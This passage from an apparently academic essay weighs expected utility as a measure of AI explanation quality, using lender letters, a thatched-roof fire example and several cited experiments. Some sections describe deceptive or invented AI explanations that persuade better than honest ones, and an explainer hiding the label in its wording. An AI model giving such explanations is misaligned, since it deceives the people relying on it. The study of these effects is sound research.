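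The other argument in *An Ambitious Vision* is that future AI systems will differ greatly from current ones, and that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working. This argument is harder to fit into Guo and colleagues' framework, which requires the evaluator to specify the decision in advance. A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how people would use their theories. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from incremental work.

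Researchers can measure an explanation's faithfulness without a definite task. According to *An Ambitious Vision*, they can replace a network's activations with the values the explanation predicts and check whether the network still performs well. But every technique currently scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones. A commenter on the post doubts that complete understanding is possible, because answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could change the answer.

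Blackwell's theorem gives a limited reason to prefer faithfulness when nobody knows what the future task will be. An ideal agent never does worse with a fuller signal than with a garbled version of it, whatever decision it later has to make. Bounded agents can do worse, as the hurried customer does with the points table, so the theorem supports keeping the fuller account but not showing it to everyone. A lender that keeps the points table can derive either short rule from it when a customer needs one, but could not recover the table from a short rule alone.

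## Choosing an explanation as a message to a listener

In the lender formula, a reader either understands an explanation or doesn't. The formula leaves out what the reader concludes from the explanation, so it doesn't show why a true sentence helps one reader and misleads another. To include those conclusions, some researchers treat an explanation as a message that a speaker chooses for a particular listener.

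Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) develop the idea in most detail in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. They assume that answers to "why" questions cite causes, and that people choose their words by predicting how a listener will respond. The second assumption comes from the rational speech act framework, which linguists and psychologists use to model conversation.

### From a "why" question to an answer

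Suppose Bob asks Alice why something happened. He knows that it happened but is unsure which of several causal models is right. A causal model lists some variables, such as whether there was a drought, and states how each depends on the others. Bob gives each possibility a probability, and Alice knows which one is actual. The account has four steps:

1. A literal listener takes Alice's message at face value. "It happened because of X" is true only where X is an actual cause, so he discards every possibility in which it is not, and rescales the probabilities of the rest.
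2. He then chooses an action by the softmax rule, with each expected utility first multiplied by a number β. A higher β means that he picks the best action more reliably.
3. Alice works out the utility U(m) that this listener would get, on average, after each message m. She favours messages with a high value of U(m) − Cost(m), where the cost covers the effort of producing the message and taking it in.
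4. A pragmatic listener also asks why Alice chose this message. He gives more weight to the possibilities in which she would have been likely to send it.

Something usually counts as an actual cause of an event if the event would not have happened without it. Harding and colleagues also count both causes when either alone would have been enough.

They define the goodness of an explanation as the listener's expected utility with it minus his expected utility without it:

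Goodness(m) = Σ P(a | m) × u(a, s) − Σ P(a | no message) × u(a, s),

where the sums run over the actions a, P is the pragmatic listener's probability of choosing an action, and s is the actual situation. Because the formula judges Bob's action by how things really are, even a true explanation can have negative goodness.

### The thatched roof

In their main example, a house with a thatched roof catches fire during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought but not whether either one causes fires. His own roof is thatched, and he is wondering whether to replace it. He considers four possibilities equally likely:

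| Action | Only thatch matters | Only drought matters | Fires need both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the roof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the roof | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose fires need both a thatched roof and a drought. Alice can truthfully say "because the roof was thatched" or "because there was a drought". Each message rules out one of the four possibilities, so they are equally informative about the causes of fires. But Bob's decision depends only on whether thatch is a cause.

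To quantify the difference, we can set β to 1 and assume that neither message carries a penalty and that Alice always sends the more useful one.

| What Bob hears | Literal Bob's chance of keeping the roof | Pragmatic Bob's chance of keeping the roof | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| "Because the roof was thatched" | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| "Because there was a drought" | 0.42 | 0.73 | −0.35 |

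The message about the drought does more harm to the pragmatic listener. He reasons that Alice would have mentioned the thatch if it had mattered, so he concludes that only the drought mattered. The message is true, but it makes him much more likely to keep a dangerous roof.

Harding and colleagues mostly assume that people always choose the best action, but under that assumption the two messages are equally useful. Keeping the roof has an expected utility of −0.5 before Bob hears anything, −1 after the message about thatch and −0.33 after the message about drought. All three are below zero, so a perfectly rational literal listener replaces the roof whichever message Alice sends. The message about thatch is better only if the listener sometimes chooses badly or the payoffs are different.

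### What listeners infer from an omission

Some earlier formal definitions required an explanation to give the listener new information. Harding and colleagues give a counterexample. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows his lateness is one reason but wonders whether Charlie is also cross about a birthday Bob forgot last week. Alice has time to name only one cause and says "because you were late". Bob already knew that, but he can infer that the birthday is not a cause, since Alice would otherwise have mentioned it. He apologises only for being late. If the right apology has a utility of 1 and the wrong one −1, the explanation raises his expected utility from 0 to 1.

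The same reasoning can mislead the applicant who had a missed payment, high debt and a job change, and whose letter cites only the first two. The letter is true, since both are actual causes, but a pragmatic reader may infer from the omission that the job change played no part.

Whether the inference is reasonable depends on why the lender left out the job change. Harding and colleagues note that a listener can conclude less from an omission if the fuller message would have been burdensome. A customer who knew that the lender's letters never name more than two signs would learn nothing from the absence of a third. Participants in Xuan and colleagues' experiment drew many unsupported conclusions from charts and equations, perhaps partly because they read each one as though a helpful person had decided what to leave out.

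One study gives direct evidence that people fill in what a machine leaves unsaid, though it tested alerts and not explanations of models. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, asked 114 people to watch for problems on four simulated drones. For half of them, a voice assistant named each problem in full, as in "drone 3, battery low". For the others, the assistant took account of what a briefing had already told them, and sometimes said only "battery low". Participants found a matching problem after 95.3% of the shortened alerts and 97.9% of the full alerts from the same assistant. They took 620 milliseconds longer to find it after a shortened alert ended, but the alert itself was 1,148 milliseconds shorter.

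People with the adaptive assistant caught 85.8% of all problems, compared with 78.5% for the others. The assistants also differed in which problems they mentioned and when, so shorter wording may not account for the whole gain. The gain was 11.5 percentage points when the briefing had covered few of the problems and a statistically insignificant 3.3 points when it had covered most of them, although simulations had predicted that the best-informed listeners would benefit most.

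The adaptive assistant knew what each person had been told because the researchers controlled the briefings. Few real speakers have this advantage. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models an explainer who is unsure how much knowledge the listener shares and lowers their estimate after a failed attempt. A very uncertain explainer lowers it a lot and may give up, even when the two share enough knowledge for another attempt to succeed. Listeners may also not cooperate. Das and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people read less into a message when they thought it came from ChatGPT rather than a person.

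Some researchers want AI systems to take the speaker's role when explaining themselves. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes systems that build a model of the user and help the user build an accurate model of the system. A blog post, *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL*, sketches a way to train an explainer. A "guesser" sees an input x and an explanation e and predicts the label y, and the explainer learns to produce explanations that make the guesser more accurate. By Bayes' rule,

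P(y | x, e) = P(y | x) × P(e | x, y) / P(e | x).

If the explanation would be equally likely whatever the label, the fraction is 1 and the explanation doesn't help. But an explainer could do well by hiding the label in the explanation's wording. One of the post's training methods reduces this risk by keeping explanations close to ones people have written.

### When no particular decision is in view

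Alice often doesn't know why Bob is asking, so Harding and colleagues define a manipulation game to stand in for whatever decisions he may face. Bob picks one variable. He scores a point for each possible set of background conditions in which changing that variable would change whether the event happens, weighted by the probability of those conditions.

Suppose that 10% of houses have thatched roofs and that there is a drought 60% of the time. If fires need both, changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought, so picking the roof scores 0.6. Picking the drought scores only 0.1, because changing the weather matters only for a thatched house. If either cause is enough, the roof scores 0.4 and the drought 0.9. Alice should therefore cite the rarer cause when fires need both and the more common one when either is enough. Harding and colleagues point to several experiments in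 which people chose causes this way. Other experiments found that listeners can infer how the causes combine from the one a speaker cites.

In the lender example, the four signs other than a missed payment can occur in 16 combinations. Adding or removing a missed payment changes the decision in 10 of them, so it scores 0.625. High debt and a job change each score 0.375, and each minor sign scores 0.125. A lender that knows nothing about a customer's purpose should therefore cite the missed payment if it contributed to the refusal. That explanation is of little use to a customer who plans to apply again and cannot undo the missed payment. The game is a reasonable substitute when the purpose is unknown, but it assumes that the listener could change any of the variables.

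### Where truth and ease of reading enter

Faithfulness enters this account through the meaning of "because". The literal listener discards every possibility in which the message would be false, so a false message makes him discard the actual situation. This often leads him to a worse choice, which gives Alice a reason to avoid false messages. But her rule has no separate penalty for falsehood, so if a false message led to a better choice than any true one, Alice would favour it. A designer who wants to strictly require truth has to limit Alice to true messages.

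Such a limit would exclude both of the lender's short rules as general statements, since each is wrong about some applicants. It would still allow "we refused you because of your missed payment and your debt", if both were causes. The lender could also make the two-of-three rule true by saying it holds for 30 of the 32 possible applicants.

A speaker who tells only the truth can still conceal a great deal. *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) describes a bank that tells a woman she would have got a loan if she had earned €100,000 instead of €50,000. This may be true even if she would also have got the loan on her existing salary had she been a man. The paper argues that an explanation should resolve the listener's puzzlement and also reveal any unfair bias against them. Harding and colleagues' formula gives weight to the bias only if it bears on one of the listener's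 decisions, such as whether to complain, so it may give the bias no weight when a customer suspects nothing and isn't considering a complaint.

Comprehensibility enters the model through the pragmatic listener's inference about what the message implies, and through the message's cost. In one of Harding and colleagues' examples, Charlie and another flatmate have both been drinking Bob's milk, and Bob wants to confront whoever did it. Confronting both has a utility of 1, and confronting only one has a utility of 0. If Alice names only Charlie and Bob interprets her literally, he finds confronting Charlie alone and confronting both equally attractive, so his expected utility is 0.5. Naming both raises it to 1, so Alice should name both unless the longer message costs at least 0.5 more.

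The length of an explanation is only a rough guide to how hard it is to interpret. "The short circuit caused the fire" and "the most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire" may refer to the same event, but most listeners have to work harder to interpret the second. Someone who had heard all about the event but didn't know the term "short circuit" might find the second easier.

Adding a reading cost to the lender example can change which explanation is best. The one-sign rule mentions one warning sign, the two-of-three rule mentions three and the full points table mentions five. Suppose that a correct prediction is worth 1 and that reading about each sign costs the customer k. Subtracting the cost from the customer's expected accuracy gives:

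| Explanation | k = 0 | k = 0.02 | k = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sign rule | 0.797 | 0.777 | 0.757 |
| Two-of-three rule | 0.850 | 0.790 | 0.730 |
| Full points table | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.500 |

The two-of-three rule is more accurate than the one-sign rule by 0.053, but the customer has to read about two more signs. The one-sign rule therefore becomes the best choice when k is above about 0.027 (0.053 / 2). At k = 0.04, reading the full table is no better than guessing without reading anything.

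Harding and colleagues assume that listeners interpret every message correctly, at some cost, though they mention a chance of misinterpretation as an alternative. The lender example includes both the cost and the chance of misinterpretation. Its reading cost should therefore cover only time and effort, since the chance of understanding already accounts for confusion.

How much reading is worthwhile also depends on the stakes. For the customer deciding whether to apply, the two-of-three rule raises expected utility by 0.275, so it is worth reading if k is below about 0.092. Above that, the customer does best with no explanation. The one-sign rule is never the best option because it adds only 0.030.

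### Measuring a gain in understanding

Harding and colleagues judge an explanation by how well the listener acts. Cope and McBurney (2021), in *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, judge it by how much better the listener understands. They describe explaining as a cooperative game between two players. The explainer and the listener interact for a number of steps, and both try to maximise

effectiveness = understanding at the end − understanding at the start.

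Understanding ranges from 0 to just under 1, and is the product of five factors:

- whether the listener reports understanding the subject (1 for yes, 0 for no)
- how compactly the listener stores the relevant information
- how far that information is connected with the listener's knowledge of other things
- how well the listener performs on fair tests of the subject, with simpler tests counting for more
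- what share of all the information about the subject the listener has.

A fair test must require both knowledge of the subject and the listener's background knowledge. To decide which tests qualify, Cope and McBurney imagine an ideal learner that starts with no knowledge. The learner must be able to get a perfect score when given both kinds of knowledge, and must score zero when given only one.

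The last factor is the closest to faithfulness, because it compares what the listener knows with the subject itself. The others describe what the listener has made of the information. Multiplying the factors means that a high score on one cannot make up for a zero on another. For example, someone who memorised the lender's points table but could not use it would score 0. Letting a single zero decide the result is sensible for test performance but questionable for self-reports. A listener with 0.8 on each of the other four factors would have an understanding score of 0.41 after saying "I understand", but 0 after denying it out of modesty.

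Effectiveness can be negative, as when an explainer confuses someone who had understood the subject. Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity and an ideal learner, and no general procedure can compute either. Cope and McBurney say that practical use would require substitutes for both. The measure also doesn't include the listener's effort, so a gain in understanding counts the same whether it took a minute or a year.

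### Testing a utility model with directions to a treasure

Researchers can test a formula for the usefulness of a message if they can simulate a listener. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) did this in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, using directions to a hidden treasure. Directions explain how to do something rather than why a model gave an output, but the task has the same structure as Harding and colleagues' account, because the speaker knows something the listener needs in order to act.

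First, 50 people each saw 24 maps and wrote a message for a partner who would see only the area around their own position. This produced 1,200 messages, with an average length of 21 words. The researchers then scored each message in three steps:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, translated the message into a rough program, which stated which moves to prefer and which parts of the map to head for.
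2. A simulated traveller followed the program while seeing only its surroundings. If the program stopped being usable, the traveller asked for a new translation.
3. After several attempts, the message received the score U = −α × (average number of translations) − β × (shortest successful path) + γ × (share of attempts that reached the treasure), where α, β and γ are weights.

For each map, Zhou and colleagues picked a message with a high score, one with a medium score and one with a low score. Another 50 people rated how helpful these messages were. A further 50 looked for the treasure without any message, and 150 did so with one message per map. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance, and the results matched them:

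| Comparison | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness rating, for each step up from low to medium to high | 17.9 points higher | 17.0 to 18.7 |
| Path length, any message compared with none | 7.7 steps shorter | 6.1 to 9.1 |
| Path length, for each step up from low to medium to high | 3.7 steps shorter | 3.0 to 4.3 |

Zhou and colleagues also tested two simpler scores. One rewarded messages only for being short. In the other, the language model chose each move directly, without writing a program first. With all three scores in the same analysis, only the full score clearly predicted the ratings. Moving from the lowest to the highest full score on a map raised the predicted rating by about 38 points, compared with less than 1 point for either alternative, so readers evidently did not value brevity for its own sake.

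The message writers also seem to have weighed length against usefulness. They didn't write more when the treasure was farther away, but they wrote much more for maps with many corridors and dead ends, where a wrong turn is a bigger setback.

The simulated traveller's performance did not always match people's ratings. People rated 15 messages as very helpful that the traveller could not follow reliably, and the traveller reliably followed 19 that people did not rate as very helpful. The 15 that people preferred were about twice as long as the 19 and more often counted out the steps. People apparently saw this detail as careful guidance, but the translation program tended to fail on it. A designer who used such a simulation to choose explanations would be optimising them partly for the program rather than for people.

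The selected messages also came from different parts of the ranking, so they differed widely in quality. It is less clear how well the score would separate two fairly good messages.

### Why one ideal listener gains and another does not

A perfectly rational listener can gain from one of Alice's explanations. This may seem to conflict with Guo and colleagues' proof that an explanation computed from a case's features and the model's output is worthless to an ideal agent. Suppose that keeping the roof has a utility of 4 instead of 1 when only drought matters. Before Alice speaks, keeping it has an expected utility of (−1 + 4 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.25, so Bob would keep it. If she tells him that the thatch was a cause, he replaces it. When fires need both drought and thatch, this raises his utility from −1 to 0.

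Both results are correct because the two listeners know different things. Guo and colleagues' agent already knows how inputs, outputs and states are related, so it can work out the explanation itself. Bob reasons just as well but doesn't know what causes fires, so he can't predict which cause Alice will cite.

The proof requires that, given the features and the output the agent has seen, the explanation does not depend on the unknown state. This condition can fail if the state includes how the system works. In Guo and colleagues' own audit of language models, for example, the unknown state was which of two models had produced a response. The explanation described features inside that model, which the prompt and the response might not reveal.

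In the lender example, one ideal listener does not know the lender's rule and considers refusal and approval equally likely for every applicant. Without an explanation, this listener predicts half of the decisions correctly. The table shows how much each explanation improves on that, ignoring reading effort, and compares this listener with an ideal one who already knows the rule and with the ordinary customer.

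| Explanation | Ideal listener who knows the rule | Ideal listener who does not | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sign rule | 0 | 0.313 | 0.297 |
| Two-of-three rule | 0 | 0.438 | 0.350 |
| Full points table | 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 |

An explanation is valuable to any listener who doesn't know the rule, but the trade-off between faithfulness and comprehensibility arises only for the customer, who may not understand the explanation.

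Guo and colleagues argue that someone who knows nothing about how a system's inputs, outputs and states are related has no basis for judging an explanation of it. Bob knows little about fires, yet he learns from Alice's answer because he understands the word "because" and assumes she knows the truth and wants to help. A customer who receives a lender's letter needs a similar reason to rely on it, but a lender that wants to avoid complaints may not deserve the same trust.

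## Where expected utility fails as a measure of explanation quality

A false letter from a lender may still lead a customer who trusts it to make a better decision. The letter then counts as a good explanation under expected utility, even though it explains nothing about how the lender decided.

### False explanations that improve decisions

Something similar happened in the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Heat maps that highlighted random words raised people's accuracy by 0.07 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.10), compared with 0.10 for heat maps of the words that mattered to the model. The random heat maps contained no information about how the model works, but their behavioural value was 70% of that of the real ones.

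The original results in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) suggest why. The model classified 87% of the reviews correctly, while people working alone classified 51% correctly, little better than guessing. When a model is so much better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often tends to improve their decisions. Participants followed the model's prediction 73.4% of the time when it came with a random heat map and 78.7% when it came with a real one. This difference was statistically significant, so the real heat maps had some effect of their own.

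But the heat maps may have done little to help people spot the model's mistakes. Suppose someone followed the model on a randomly chosen 78.7% of the reviews and gave the opposite answer on the rest. They would be right 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71.2% of the time. Participants with real heat maps did only slightly better, at 72.5%.

Lai and Tan also gave some participants false figures for the model's accuracy. People told it was about 50% accurate, which would make its predictions worthless, still did significantly better than people who saw the predictions with no figure. When the researchers added that 50% meant 5 correct answers out of 10, most of the benefit disappeared, so making the false statement easier to understand reduced its utility.

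Jessica Hullman doubts that anyone would want to base a research programme on the view that an explanation is worth having if it leads to better decisions, "regardless of how meaningless" it is.

An invented example shows the problem more exactly. An adviser answers yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI. The AI is right 80% of the time, and the adviser alone is right 60% of the time. A faithful explanation shows her that the AI relies on crude rules, so she follows it only half the time. An invented explanation sounds so sensible that she follows it 90% of the time. Assume that how often she follows the AI does not depend on whether it is right in that case, and that she is right 60% of the time when she ignores it. Her accuracy is then

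q × A + (1 − q) × 0.6,

where A is the AI's accuracy and q is the share of cases in which she follows it.

| AI's accuracy | Faithful explanation (q = 0.5) | Invented explanation (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The invented explanation has higher expected utility whenever the AI is more accurate than the adviser, and lower expected utility whenever the AI is less accurate. The explanation's claims about the AI affect expected utility only by changing q.

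### Possible repairs

A defender of expected utility could reply that this decision problem is too narrow, because it leaves out the risk that an AI system meets new kinds of cases and becomes less accurate without anyone noticing. Including a realistic risk of this may not change the result. Let p be the probability that the AI's accuracy has fallen from 80% to 40%. The adviser's expected accuracy is then 0.70 − 0.20p with the faithful explanation and 0.78 − 0.36p with the invented one, so the invented explanation is still better whenever p is below 0.5.

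The faithful explanation does better if it also reveals the deterioration. Suppose it helps the adviser notice when the AI has become unreliable and stop following it, raising her accuracy in those cases from 50% to 60%. The faithful explanation then has the higher expected utility when p is above about 0.31. Widening the problem therefore helps only if faithful explanations help people notice failures, and if those failures are common or serious enough.

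Another reply is that the comparison leaves out a better option. An adviser who learned that the AI was right 80% of the time, and therefore always followed it, would also be right 80% of the time. In Lai and Tan's experiment, a true statement that the model was about 87% accurate led to the highest human accuracy, 74.6%. But participants still fell well short of the model's accuracy. An exaggerated figure might have brought them closer, but Lai and Tan tested only false figures that were too low.

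Researchers can also design experiments in which persuasion alone earns nothing. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge whether an AI had correctly answered hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each participant saw eight problems, and the AI's answer was right for exactly four of them. Accepting more answers regardless of whether they were right would therefore not improve anyone's expected score. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. (The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published ones.)

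| What participants saw with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Answer and summary of the AI's reasoning | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

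Arguments for the answer led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Arguments on both sides led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In their data, however, the full reasoning led to the same overall accuracy as the two-sided arguments, and the groups were small enough that some of these differences could be due to chance.

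A balanced test like this one stops the measure from rewarding blind trust, but the measure then no longer estimates how useful an explanation would be with an AI that is usually right.

Another possible repair is to score the adviser's beliefs instead of her actions, but whether this helps depends on which beliefs the evaluator scores. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) contrasts speakers who try to give a listener accurate beliefs with those who try to improve what the listener does. Suppose the faithful explanation leads the adviser to think the AI has a 50% chance of being right, so she follows it half the time, and the invented one leads her to think it has a 90% chance, so she follows it 90% of the time. The true figure is 80%, so the invented explanation gives her the more accurate belief about the AI's reliability. To favor the faithful explanation,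 the evaluator would have to score her beliefs about how the AI reaches its answers, which makes faithfulness part of the goal.

A truth constraint does this openly. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) gives a speaker the utility

λ × honesty + (1 − λ) × helpfulness,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Honesty is positive for a true statement and negative for a false one, and helpfulness is the utility that the listener gets by acting on it. If honesty is worth 1 or −1, the invented explanation leads by 0.08 on helpfulness and trails by 2 on honesty, so the faithful one wins when λ is above about 0.04. That figure depends on the units, as the weights in any such sum do.

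A designer can avoid choosing λ by allowing only true explanations. This rule would exclude the invented explanation whatever its benefits, but not true statements that mislead, such as blaming a fire on a drought without mentioning the thatched roof it also depended on. The rule is also hard to apply to a heat map, which can be more or less accurate rather than simply true or false, so someone still has to decide how much inaccuracy to allow. The truth constraint is the most reliable of these repairs because it does not depend on the AI's accuracy, but it is an added requirement that does not follow from expected utility.

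### Explainers with interests of their own

So far the explainer has wanted the reader to decide well. *Attention to Entropic Communication* (2023) models a more general case. Alice knows more than Bob about his situation but can send him only a limited amount of information. Bob's action affects both of them, and Alice chooses the message with the best expected result for herself, which may be bad for Bob.

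The lender may be in Alice's position. Take the applicant with a missed payment, high debt and one minor sign, who could get the loan by paying off the debt and reapplying. Suppose that the loan is worth 1 to the applicant, that paying off the debt costs 0.2, and that the lender expects to lose 0.5 on the loan. The lender can truthfully cite either of the two larger signs:

| Sign cited in the letter | What the applicant does | Applicant's gain | Lender's gain |
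|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | pays it off and reapplies | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Missed payment | gives up, since it cannot be undone | 0 | 0 |

A lender that cares only about its own utility will cite the missed payment. Requiring the lender to tell the truth does not prevent this, because both letters are true.

Hullman describes a talk in which the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg argued more broadly that a company has little reason to tell a refused applicant what really decided the case, because the applicant could then make the smallest change that reverses the decision. Explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP often disagree, and small changes to a model can greatly change an explanation, so the company can choose an explanation that is faithful by some definition but hides what matters. Von Luxburg concluded that trying to guarantee good explanations has little value when the two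 sides' interests conflict, and that laws creating a right to explanation overlook this.

Her argument is strongest when the company may choose both the method and the question. A regulator could remove much of that freedom by requiring lenders to name the easiest change that would have led to approval. The lender in the example would then have to mention the debt. This rule would be much harder to enforce for a large network, because checking the answer could require a long search through possible changes.

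Readers cannot reliably protect themselves from misleading explanations. *When AI Persuades* (2026) found that most users based their trust more on the explanation than on the facts or the AI system. Users trusted manipulated explanations almost as much as harmless ones. In an experiment with 1,199 participants, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about news headlines more than honest ones did, whether the headline was true or false. The researchers had not planned this comparison. They suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional, but a lender's letters have less room for novelty or emotion.

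An evaluator can still use expected utility to expose a conflict of interest by counting only the reader's utilities. By that measure, the letter about debt is worth 0.8 and the letter about the missed payment is worth nothing. A regulator could cite this result when objecting to the letter about the missed payment, but it gives the lender no reason to send the one about debt instead.

### One explanation for several readers

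Even an explainer with no interests of its own may have to favour some readers over others. Suppose the lender must publish a single explanation for the auditor, the customer with time to read and the customer in a hurry. Using the expected accuracies from the prediction task, the results are:

| Explanation | Auditor | Customer | Hurried customer | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sign rule | 0.813 | 0.797 | 0.797 | 0.802 | 0.797 |
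| Two-of-three rule | 0.929 | 0.850 | 0.719 | 0.833 | 0.719 |
| Full points table | 0.975 | 0.700 | 0.550 | 0.742 | 0.550 |

The two-of-three rule has the highest average, so a lender that wants as many correct predictions as possible should publish it. The one-sign rule is best for whichever reader does worst, so a lender that gives priority to the worst-off reader should publish that one instead. Expected utility theory is about how one person should choose under uncertainty, and it doesn't determine which of these aims is right.

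The average also depends on who reads the explanations. Among customers alone, the two-of-three rule gives more correct predictions than the one-sign rule only if fewer than about 40% of them are in a hurry. A simple average also gives the auditor's mistakes no more weight than a customer's, although the auditor might be the only person who could find a fault affecting thousands of people. If the auditor's accuracy counted about seven times as much as each customer's, the full points table would score highest.

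The lender could instead give each reader the explanation that suits them. The three readers' average accuracy would then be 0.874, higher than with any single explanation, and none of them would be worse off. This is the best solution when the lender can tell the readers apart or let them choose, but it does not work for a notice on a wall or for customers who do not realise that they are about to skim.

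Some of the people affected never see the explanation. A physician reads the explanation of a risk score, for example, but the patient has the biopsy. An earlier framework matched explanation methods to six kinds of people, such as a system's developers, its operators and the people it makes decisions about. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, argues that this framework leaves out others who have to judge whether the system is acceptable, including policymakers, ethicists and social scientists. Their questions often concern the whole practice and would not be part of any single reader's decision problem.

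### When nobody knows the decision

An evaluator may know who will read an explanation but not what they will decide or how bad each mistake would be. Doctors, for example, may consider a missed diagnosis worse in a younger patient than in an older one. Guo and colleagues propose a robust analysis that compares explanations across many utility functions.

Their method uses a family of simple decision problems about a state with two possible values, such as whether the lender's model will refuse an applicant. Each problem has a threshold, the probability at which the decision-maker switches from one action to the other. A customer who would apply only if the chance of refusal were below 20% has a threshold of 20%. Guo and colleagues cite a theorem by Hu and Wu that these problems are enough to compare two signals. If one signal is at least as useful to an ideal agent as the other at every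 threshold, it is at least as useful in every decision problem about that state, which is Blackwell's condition for being more informative.

The lender's two short rules pass this test. An ideal reader knows how often each rule is right but sees only its prediction for one applicant. The model refuses 15 out of 16 applicants when the two-of-three rule predicts a refusal, and 1 out of 16 when it predicts an approval. For the one-sign rule, the figures are 13 out of 16 and 3 out of 16. The two-of-three rule is therefore at least as useful as the one-sign rule for this reader at every threshold.

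Other pairs have no such order. Consider two more rules, each of which matches the model on 28 of the 32 applicants:

- The sure-refusal rule predicts a refusal only for a missed payment together with high debt or a job change. All 12 of the refusals it predicts are correct, but the model also refuses 4 of the other 20 applicants.
- The sure-approval rule predicts a refusal for anyone with a missed payment, and for anyone with both high debt and a job change. All 12 of the approvals it predicts are correct, but the model also approves 4 of the other 20 applicants.

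The next table shows how much each rule raises the expected utility of a customer who is deciding whether to apply. Not applying has a utility of 0.

| Utility of a loan | Utility of a refusal | Threshold | Sure-refusal rule | Two-of-three rule | Sure-approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 20% | 0 | 0.344 | 0.375 |
| 1 | −1 | 50% | 0.375 | 0.438 | 0.375 |
| 4 | −1 | 80% | 0.375 | 0.344 | 0 |

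A customer who fears refusal needs to know when approval is certain. When the sure-refusal rule predicts approval, this customer still faces a 20% chance of refusal, and at that risk applying is worth exactly nothing. A customer with little to lose will apply unless refusal is almost certain, so the sure-approval rule is of no use to them. The two-of-three rule has the highest fidelity but is the best choice only for the customer in the middle row.

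Robust analysis therefore gives only a partial order, in which one explanation ranks above another if it is at least as good for every decision. Many pairs cannot be ranked because which explanation is better depends on the decision. In Palod and colleagues' experiment with real readers, the full reasoning and the two-sided arguments led to equal accuracy. The two-sided arguments would be better if accepting a wrong answer were worse than rejecting a right one, and the full reasoning would be better if rejecting a right answer were worse.

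Even a partial order lets the evaluator discard the one-sign rule for this ideal reader without knowing anything about the decision. The evaluator can also rank more pairs by ruling out unlikely thresholds. For example, if every customer's threshold is between 25% and 75%, the two-of-three rule is at least as good as both of the rules that match 28 applicants.

Guo and colleagues also define a single robust value, the smallest gain over all the thresholds. This value is always zero, because someone with a threshold close to 0% or 100% would take the same action in almost any circumstances, so even perfect information is worth almost nothing to them. To get a meaningful figure, the evaluator has to leave out the extreme thresholds, and choosing which ones to leave out again requires some knowledge of the decisions people face.

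A more basic limitation is that the theorem, like Blackwell's, assumes an ideal reader. To compare explanations for ordinary readers, researchers would have to measure how well those readers make each kind of decision separately.

### Understanding and reasons apart from decisions

Suppose a customer who was refused a loan has decided never to borrow again and cannot appeal. No explanation could change what she does, so every explanation has zero value to her in Guo and colleagues' framework. But she may still want to know why the lender turned her down.

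Expected utility fails partly because people value understanding for its own sake. Astronomers study how distant galaxies formed without expecting anyone to act on the answer. The same curiosity may lead a researcher to study how a neural network does arithmetic.

Expected utility theory can account for this wish, because a utility function may include anything a person cares about. The evaluator could assign the customer a utility of 0.3 for knowing the true reason, but the formula cannot show that 0.3 is the right number. The evaluator also has to attach this utility to real understanding, so faithfulness has to be part of what the customer values from the start. If the utility depended only on whether she felt satisfied, an invented story would do just as well, and the problem of the persuasive adviser's explanation would return.

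She may also think the lender owes her its reasons. Kasirzadeh imagines Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Nora wants a factually true account, and a "just-so story" that merely makes sense of the rejection would not be enough.

A claim of this kind is difficult to represent as a utility, even a large one. Suppose that writing a letter costs the lender 0.01, and that only one refused customer in 1,000 would benefit from knowing the reasons, with a gain of 5. The average gain per letter is 0.005, which is less than the cost, so maximising expected utility means sending no letters. If the lender owes each customer its reasons, it cannot withhold them because of this calculation, just as a court would not deny someone a hearing because most defendants do not want one. A defender of expected utility could treat the duty as a limit on the available actions and maximise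 utility within it. This is consistent, but the limit comes from ethics or law. For example, a Canadian bill of 2022 would have required companies to give the "reasons or principal factors" behind an automated prediction.

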